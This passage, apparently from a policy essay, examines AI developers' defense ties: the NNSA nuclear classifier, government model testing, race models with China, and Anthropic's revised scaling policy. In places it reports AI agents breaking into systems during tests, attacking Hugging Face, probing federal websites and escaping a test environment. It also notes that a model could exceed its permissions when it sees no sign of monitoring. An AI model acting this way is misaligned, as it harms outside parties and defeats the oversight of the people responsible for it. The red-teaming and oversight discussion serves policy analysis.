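In the tabletop exercises, the developers' engineers and policy experts play through imagined crises with officials. Developers might learn from an exercise that officers under time pressure stop checking a model's summaries, which would be hard to discover in their own laboratories. The Pentagon, in turn, is supposed to use the developers' forecasts of risks from coming models to "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the dangers it learns about.

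Other clauses mainly help the military adopt AI. All four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies to help it deliver the technology on a larger scale. Google agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly. The seminars could prevent some misuse by training the customer, but they don't change the model.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 goes further by posting engineers to military commands to help staff install and use the company's models. An engineer who sits beside the users will see failures that nobody would report through official channels, and these could be the most valuable safety information in the arrangement. But the engineer's job under this clause is to make the system work for the command, and anything they learn may be too secret to share with the colleagues who train the next model. The government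 blacked out the amendment's section on system oversight.

None of the clauses The Intercept described requires a developer to change a model because of what the developer learns. Developers also may not hear how their models perform in war. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If a model contributed to a disaster like that, its developer would need to know in order to fix the model.

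### The nuclear classifier

The clearest safety benefit of a tie to government came from outside the Pentagon. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Power stations, cancer treatments and bombs all depend on the same physics, and some of the details that make an answer dangerous are secret, so Anthropic could not check Claude's answers against them.

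NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment, a practice called red-teaming. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a security classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

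The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made changes and tried again. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

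Those three figures are enough to estimate the mix of prompts in the test. Every error was a missed weapons query, so the overall error rate of 3.8 percent equals the 5.2 percent miss rate times the share of prompts that were harmful, which makes that share about 73 percent. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless. By the rule used for missile parts in the Minuteman example, 81 harmless prompts without a false alarm show with 95 percent confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3.7 percent.

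Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because very few real users want to build a bomb. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, a rate the test could easily have missed. In a million conversations, it would catch about 948 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

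In practice, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. It covered only part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025, and the company published no detection rate for real conversations.

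The classifier still shows what government expertise can add, because Anthropic would have had to guess which questions mattered if it had built a filter alone. Anthropic also offered to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, so that competitors could build similar filters with the NNSA. Unlike a military model with fewer refusals, the classifier protects people with no connection to the customer.

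### Government tests of unreleased models

The Commerce Department has a small center that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that the center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

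By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, CAISI's parent agency, approved the NSA's flawed random number generator in 2006.) Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets evaluators measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, and so how much depends on those refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

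These tests cover national security risks, such as a model helping with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. They assess the potential for misuse more than reliability or alignment. A model could pass them and still invent facts in a report or exceed its permissions when there were no signs of monitoring.

The center's capacity has also shrunk just as more developers agreed to work with it. The Associated Press reported that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The center has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in the fall the White House asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics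 fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

CAISSI has continued to work. In October it published DualChem, a chemistry test, with Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test is meant to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

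The National Security Agency has the leading role on hacking. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they may also decline, because the order rules out any licensing requirement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had finished the framework by August but had not published it.

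Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The NSA also has an interest in the result, because it breaks into foreign computers and may want to use the very models that score dangerously high on its test. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, but the agency may prefer to keep a dangerous ability available rather than see the developer remove it.

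### Are these benefits the result of defense revenue?

The most useful ties began before the large defense contracts. Anthropic started its nuclear work 15 months before its Pentagon agreement and signed its testing agreement with the Commerce Department 11 months before the Pentagon agreement. Neither Anthropic nor NIST mentioned payment when announcing this work.

The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 is another test of whether their relationship depended on revenue. If it did, the safety work should have ended with the contract.

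| Anthropic's tie to government | Began | Part of a defense contract? | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear red-teaming with the NNSA | April 2024 | No | Under review from March 2026 |
| Model testing by the Commerce Department | August 2024 | No | Reportedly continued in April 2026 |
| Briefings and risk forecasts for the Pentagon | July 2025 | Yes | Ended with the agreement |
| NSA use of Mythos | By April 2026 | Terms not public | Began despite the designation |

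Civilian testing was still going on in April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's center was testing Mythos. Anthropic had decided not to release the model publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had briefed both the department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, on what Mythos could do. More than 40 companies and organizations got access to the model, but CISA did not.

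Intelligence agencies meanwhile worked with Anthropic to try Mythos on the government's classified systems. The model found weaknesses within hours, according to the trade publication Capacity, citing the Associated Press, although the AP's source cautioned that finding a flaw that quickly did not mean the model could exploit it. Officials got the early warning expected under the hopeful argument from a company that their own defense secretary had declared a risk. They wanted access because the model was unusually capable, even though Anthropic had lost its contract.

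The joint nuclear safety work was less certain to continue. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson did not say whether the joint work would continue. Anthropic could keep running the classifier it had built, but it would need the NNSA's help to learn about new warning signs or test a more capable Claude.

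A dispute over a military contract thus put a separate safety project at risk. A developer that had sold nothing to the Pentagon might have avoided such a dispute. In this way defense revenue made the government's expertise harder to rely on, although the damage came from the president's order rather than the loss of the money.

Military business may still help indirectly by paying for security clearances and for staff who know how to handle classified information. A developer with cleared researchers can take part in tests that others cannot. The NNSA partly avoided this problem by writing its list of warning signs for people without the highest clearances, but some knowledge cannot be shared in that form. The strongest safety argument for defense revenue is that it helps a company maintain the staff and facilities for classified safety work, although companies have not needed it to start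 that work.

### When developers forecast their own risks

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the risk forecasts partly because of developers' financial incentives. A developer that sells the Pentagon a product while also telling it how dangerous that product and its successors will be has a reason to play down any danger that might delay a sale. It also has a reason to exaggerate other dangers, since a warning that its next model will be a formidable cyberweapon also advertises that model to a military customer. Khlaaf cited the forecasts' "speculative 'existential' risks" as an example of exaggerated danger.

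She also doubts that the developers are competent to do this. She pointed to the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models committed during tests, which suggest that the companies are not good at predicting what a model will do. She thinks even an honest, skilled developer should not have the final say on risks that could kill people, and she called such an arrangement a "subversion of democratic processes".

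The argument for the forecasts is that only a developer knows how its unreleased models are turning out. The contracts cite the laboratories' "clear vision" of what is coming as the reason for the forecasts. An official who refused to hear from developers would learn about a new danger later than necessary. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment to The Intercept. OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate work, including cyber defense, and refuse uses that cross its published limits, but this does not answer the complaint about forecasts.

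Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported government testing of AI models, which suggests that they do not want to be the only judges of their own. Anthropic acknowledged that a private company would find it hard to evaluate nuclear risks alone, and it brought in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to do the red-teaming. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Commerce Department's testers more money and support. The companies might still prefer a friendly, voluntary tester to a regulator, so these actions do not show that they would accept a regulator with the power to block a release.

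Khlaaf is right that a forecast should not settle whether a model is safe, but the Pentagon should still ask developers for forecasts and check them. A developer could state in advance how well its next model will do on a particular test, and the Pentagon could compare the prediction with the result. Over several models, officials would learn whose forecasts to trust. They could not check vague warnings about an arms race this way, because no test could prove them wrong.

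They would also need evaluators who do not depend on the developers. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements with the government restrict outside work. These centers would have no stake in whether a developer's model passes. But many of them depend on Pentagon contracts, so they could resist pressure from OpenAI more easily than pressure from the Pentagon. A civilian agency with its own budget would be more independent of both, which makes the weakness of the Commerce Department's center more serious.

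The conflict of interest would exist without any defense revenue, since developers assess their own models before every commercial release. A defense contract makes it worse in one way, because the government receiving the developer's forecast is also its customer.

### People and rules

People carry knowledge between government and developers more effectively than briefings do. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and took a seat on its safety and security committee. Someone who has spent years defending military networks can help a developer protect its models from foreign spies and understand the military as a customer. OpenAI won its Pentagon agreement the following year, but the timing is not evidence that he had any part in it.

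People from AI companies have also taken government roles. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the institute that would become CAISI. In June 2025, the month OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, the Army Reserve commissioned the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as a lieutenant colonel to advise it on technology. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, led the administration's cost-cutting drive until the end of May 2025, less than two months before xAI's Pentagon award.

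An official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to write a damaging evaluation of its model, and one who used to work there may trust its methods too readily. But excluding such people could leave evaluators who do not understand the technology. Inexperienced evaluators helped make the NSA's computer security program of the 1980s slow and unpredictable, and an agency with $10 million a year will struggle to train its own experts. Rules that keep former employees away from their old company's models would address part of the problem without excluding them from evaluation work. Musk's case was different because he still owned the business while he had influence over its customer.

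The developers also help shape government policy on AI. The June order tells agencies to design the testing framework with them and lets participating companies help choose which trusted partners get early access to their models. The 2025 agreements invite the same companies to shape the Pentagon's strategy for buying AI. Their technical knowledge is useful in both roles, but a developer that helps decide how the government tests models has reason to argue for tests its own models can pass, and one that advises the Pentagon on buying AI has reason to recommend buying more.

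So far, the resulting rules let developers opt out. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, concluded from what Mythos found in classified systems that the government should make such evaluations mandatory before release (The Next Web, 2026). That requirement would give officials an early view of every frontier model, including those from companies that want nothing from the Pentagon.

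## National-security framing and the race with China

Senator Warner's proposed mandatory evaluations would hold back every American frontier model until officials had tested it. President Trump rejects such delays because of China. He told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

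The Pentagon buys AI with China in mind, and that could change how a developer behaves even if the contracts are small. A customer trying to stay ahead rewards the first company to deliver a new capability, so developers lose more by finishing second. Pentagon officials treat a Chinese lead as a military danger, which makes a Chinese competitor's success look much worse than lost sales. This view also gives developers a patriotic argument against regulation.

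### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

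A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward other teams. It does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

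*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, a *μ* of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk triples to 60 percent. The table also shows the results when teams know more about each other.

| What each team knows | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
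|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 45% | 67% |

In this model, knowing capabilities is dangerous because it lets a team see when skipping precautions is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by skipping them, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same. Having fewer competitors usually reduces the risk. With two teams instead of five, the risk at full enmity falls from 60 percent to zero if no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and from 67 to 42 percent if every team knows them all.

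Of these quantities, defense revenue would most plausibly change enmity. A large order that only the winner could get would raise it by making losing worse. But the Pentagon has spread its classified work over eight companies, which should, if anything, reduce rivalry among American developers. Its payments are also too small to matter much. If they raised *e* by 1 percent, from 0.5 to 0.505, the risk would rise from 20 to 20.8 percent. Convincing a chief executive that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe could raise *e* far more, at no cost to the Pentagon.

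The Pentagon's threat briefings could also raise the risk if they show developers how close Chinese laboratories are. At an enmity of 0.5, going from no knowledge to full knowledge more than doubles the risk. The contracts should hardly change the number of frontier developers, because they are too small to pay for a new one. They should also hardly change *μ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, because it depends mainly on the technology.

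The model leaves out a great deal. It has one finish line, while real developers release a new AI system every few months and can recover from a bad one. It also treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety work makes an AI system more useful. It is better at showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk of disaster than at predicting how large that risk is.

### Leads, fear and the growth of risk

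In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A bigger lead allows more caution, so Trump's remark supports the opposite policy from the one he drew from it. If the United States really leads by a lot, its developers can use some of that lead for testing and still finish first. Competition with China is a better argument against delay when the race is close.

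*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) also suggests that the pressure is strongest on those who are behind. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their general taste for risk did not explain their choices well. Players continued to make unsafe choices even when they faced substantial personal risk, because each player's best move depended on what the others were doing. The players were individuals who did not have engineers, regulators or a reputation to consider. But if the result carries over to AI developers, telling a developer that it is about to lose to China is more dangerous than telling it that China is a rival.

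*Racing to Ruin* (2026) offers a reason to doubt that competitors would stop once the technology became frightening enough. In one version of its model, a company that stops advancing still faces the danger from its existing technology. It keeps earning profits only until a disaster ends them, so it discounts those profits by the annual chance of disaster as well as the interest rate.

Suppose the interest rate and the annual chance of disaster are both 5 percent, for a combined rate of 10 percent. A more advanced model that raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point brings the combined rate to 11 percent, so it must bring in 10 percent more profit to be worth building. If the annual chance of disaster is already 45 percent, the same increase raises the combined rate from 50 to 51 percent, and 2 percent more profit is enough. A danger that is severe but no longer growing does not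 stop the race, because the companies have little expected future profit left to lose.

Race framing could have a similar effect. An executive who believes that a Chinese victory would probably ruin the country anyway has less reason to worry about a small extra risk from the company's own model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to governments. In its model, the United States and China choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model includes a variable for the winner's advantage, *W*, and allows for the loser's subordination to the winner.

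A simplified version shows why these values matter. If China has paused, the United States has an 85 percent chance of gaining *W* by racing and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of *C*. Racing is worthwhile only if 0.85*W* is greater than 0.15*C*, so the gain from winning must be more than about 18 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. A government that sees AI as one more industry will probably keep to the pause, while one that expects the winner to dominate the world permanently may not, even if both accept the same 15 percent estimate.

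### Is the race a story?

*W* depends on beliefs that people can encourage. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even if no one is racing. Such talk may convince each side that the other will not stop, and so start a race.

People who describe AI development as a race with China often gain from doing so. Developers can use this framing to ask for contracts and lighter rules, and officials can use it to ask for larger budgets. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast written as a story, in which American leaders face the possibility of AIs going rogue but believe they must keep building more capable systems or "catastrophically lose to China". The essay calls the forecast speculative science fiction. But American leaders who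 believed it would act on it, and Chinese leaders who saw this would have good reason to speed up too.

An argument can be true even if someone profits from it, so it is better to ask whether the people making it act as if they believe it. The Pentagon's record on this is mixed. Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China* asked how the country could win while its government attacked the companies in the race. A government that put the race above everything else would hardly have tried to cut a leading American developer off from its suppliers. But its intelligence agencies kept using Anthropic's best model, which suggests that some officials took the competition with China more seriously than the dispute with the company.

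Trump has not treated the race as his only concern either. Condon reported that in the same week Trump ruled out slowing AI development, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

### Which came first, the argument or the contract?

The developers used the China argument before they had Pentagon agreements of their own. In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in a Washington Post essay a choice between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments. OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract eleven months later. In October 2024 Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a lead by building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. Anthropic received its award nine months later. Hassabis and Manyika cited global competition in February 2025, five months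 before Google's award.

The agreements therefore did not create the argument, but the hope of winning them might have encouraged it, because two of the companies were already preparing for national security work. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use six months before Altman's essay, and Anthropic had written exceptions for intelligence agencies four months before Amodei's.

The developers also used the argument for different purposes. In its March 2025 proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, which it said would burden American companies to China's benefit, and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic's proposal cited the same rivalry to ask for government testing of powerful models and tighter controls on chip exports. Both companies had Pentagon agreements within four months, so an interest in defense money cannot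 explain this difference.

The two requests also differed in who would bear the burden. Relief from state laws and copyright claims was probably worth far more to OpenAI than a contract capped at $200 million. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and did little harm to Anthropic. Government testing, however, would have placed some burden on Anthropic, and a Pentagon contract did not turn the company against regulation. In September 2025, two months into its agreement, it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

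### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The new version drops the company's earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

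Anthropic now keeps one list of precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do and another of more ambitious measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will publicly grade its own progress toward them.

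#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that they would not help someone make a biological weapon. Yet longer laboratory studies had not shown that the danger was high, and by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade many people.

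Federal officials had also turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and showed little interest in safety rules. Finally, the company doubted that it could provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

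Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". The policy's introduction refers to "other frontier AI developers" and does not mention China.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough. Anthropic's leaders thought models could reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

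He opposed such a pause because he did not expect other developers to join it. He also thought outsiders would see it as a false alarm because the evidence was so unclear. But he did not rule out a pause to raise the alarm if the evidence and the politics changed.

Anthropic wrote that a "collective action problem" drove the change, while Karnofsky does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and said the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. They agree that one company should not promise to stop unilaterally. Karnofsky also credited the old policy with some of Anthropic's best safety work. Its firm requirements got busy teams across the company to build strong defenses against people trying to trick Claude into helping with biological and chemical weapons. A public goal that the company can revise may not get the same attention.

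#### What the critics said

According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Karnofsky had already responded to this charge, arguing that the company had always been free to revise the policy and that its text had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and asked to be held to it.

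Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, saw the change as a bad sign about the technology. In remarks quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, he said Anthropic believed it had to enter "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities.

#### Was the Pentagon involved?

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to pressure from the Pentagon and noted that both stories broke on the same day. An anonymous source quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* said the two were "separate and unrelated". An Anthropic spokeswoman also denied a connection, as did Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in an interview carried by SouthGATV. The source and the spokeswoman had an interest in denying one, but the evidence supports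 them.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, starting months before Anthropic won its Pentagon agreement and well before the two sides began to argue about usage restrictions. Anthropic published the policy with a roadmap and a first risk report, which it could not have written in a day. The change also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, because his demands concerned how the military could use Claude and the old pledge concerned when Anthropic would stop training new models. If Anthropic had been trying to satisfy him, it would have given up its two bans, which it publicly refused to do two days later.

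The ultimatum could still have affected when Anthropic made the announcement, since a company may prefer to publish bad news while reporters are busy with another story. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic did this. The ultimatum might equally have been a reason to wait, because Anthropic was seeking public approval for its principles that week and dropping a safety pledge could have undermined that effort.

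An indirect link is more plausible. The administration that threatened Anthropic also created the political climate that the company cited as a reason for the change. Administration officials repeatedly talked about winning against China, and Anthropic concluded that they would not make its competitors pause. Race framing may therefore have weakened a safety commitment by making regulation less likely, which would have affected a developer with no defense revenue in the same way.

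Commercial rivals probably mattered more than China in Anthropic's decision to soften its safety rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic Softens Safety Rules to Compete While Risking Blacklist to Fight Pentagon*, the Wall Street Journal reported that before pausing work on a dangerous model, Anthropic would now consider whether a competitor had already released something comparable.

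### Two developers in November 2026

The old pledge might have begun to bind within nine months. One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

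Under the February policy, the announcement does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, complete records of its important development work, systematic tests of Claude's alignment and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to show that even state-backed users could not cause a catastrophe with its models, but does not guarantee that it will meet that standard itself.

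Losing the Pentagon's business did not slow Anthropic down. In its October prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. It would allow outside evaluators into the company but slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which had become one of the Pentagon's main suppliers, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman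 suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

OpenAI had also stopped work on its own models twice in 2026. It first paused in July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause followed an agent's escape from its test environment and came "at a real competitive cost".

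OpenAI, the Pentagon's supplier, paused and the company the Pentagon had expelled did not, but this difference does not show that defense revenue makes developers more careful. OpenAI paused because its own agents had caused alarming incidents, and a call for shared limits requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until other developers accept it. The idea also predates OpenAI's military business. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever were already urging democratic control over the limits of very powerful AI in 2023.

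Anthropic also still had some military ties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. Anthropic is therefore a poor example of a developer without defense work.

The two companies' positions also overlap. According to Fudan University, Anthropic too proposed a pause in 2026, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and that others can verify it. That would require both the United States and China. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. They gave the same reason for not stopping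 even though Anthropic was about to lose its Pentagon agreement and Google DeepMind was about to expand its military work.

The comparison counts against the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that defense revenue makes even a temporary pause impossible. OpenAI had an agreement for classified work and a customer that wanted new models within 30 days of release, and it still stopped training when its agents misbehaved. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have stopped for longer, or over a danger that had not made the news.

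### The case for supplying one's own government

The best argument for working with the Pentagon is that it lets a safety-minded developer influence how the most dangerous uses of AI develop. This argument does not depend on the money. China has capable developers, several of which release models that anyone can download and modify, and China's armed forces will use AI whatever American companies decide. If the most careful American developers refuse to sell to the Pentagon, it will buy from less careful ones, and the United States will have the same weapons with worse safeguards. On this view, a developer that cares about safety should stay at the frontier and supply its own government.

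Security is a more specific reason. A developer's precautions do little good if a foreign intelligence service can steal the model and remove them, and RAND's finding suggests that no company can prevent this alone. A developer that works closely with its own government is more likely to get the help it needs. A safe lead over China could also give developers more time, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows.

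Anthropic's conduct suggests that at least one developer believes this. On the day of the ban, when it had little left to gain from the Pentagon, the company repeated in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security use of AI except the two it had refused.

One weakness of the argument is that every developer can consider itself the careful one, and each that joins the race adds a competitor. In the model with a *μ* of 2 and full enmity, going from four teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In the model, all teams respond to pressure in the same way, and a careful developer would deny that this applies to it. But Anthropic dropped its pledge on the grounds that it could not reasonably stop while others continued, so it responds to at least some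 of the same pressure.

A supplier's influence also depends on whether the customer still needs the supplier, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. OpenAI did win limits on surveillance, but only after public criticism.

A lead over China makes the world safer only if whoever holds it is willing to use it to slow down. Altman and Amodei have both called for a slowdown, which suggests they would give up some speed if everyone else did, but the U.S. government, their most powerful customer, has said it wants to keep the lead.

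## Secrecy and outside checks

OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms in March 2026 while customers were deleting ChatGPT. In September it stopped training its models within hours of disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites. In both cases the public knew what had happened. If an agent misbehaves on a classified network, few people will find out, and those who do could go to prison for telling others.

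How much a failure costs a developer depends largely on who learns about it. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 3 percent to 1 percent, and that a failure would cost the developer $500 million in lost sales, resignations and lawsuits if it became public. If the public would learn of a failure 80 percent of the time, the precaution saves an expected $8 million (0.02 × 0.8 × $500 million), so it is worth buying. If secrecy lowers the chance of discovery to 10 percent, the expected saving is only $1 million, and a developer that cares only about money will skip the precaution.

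The military may notice a failure that the public never hears about, and it can punish the developer by canceling the contract, though the officials who approved the system may prefer to keep its failure quiet. Even if the military always noticed and always canceled a $100 million contract, the precaution would save the developer only another $2 million, for a total of $3 million, which is still less than the precaution costs.

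Lawsuits are also a weaker threat in military work. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs. To qualify, a contractor must have followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers it knew about. This rule gives contractors a reason to report known dangers but less reason to look for new ones. It is unclear whether the protection would cover a general-purpose AI model, which the developer designs largely on its own.

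Secrecy has limits. Reporters revealed Google's part in Project Maven, and within days they reported Claude's role in the war with Iran. If the military and the public use the same model, a flaw in it will probably show up in civilian use as well. The incentive problem is therefore worst for flaws that exist only in a military version or matter only in military work.

### What outsiders can see

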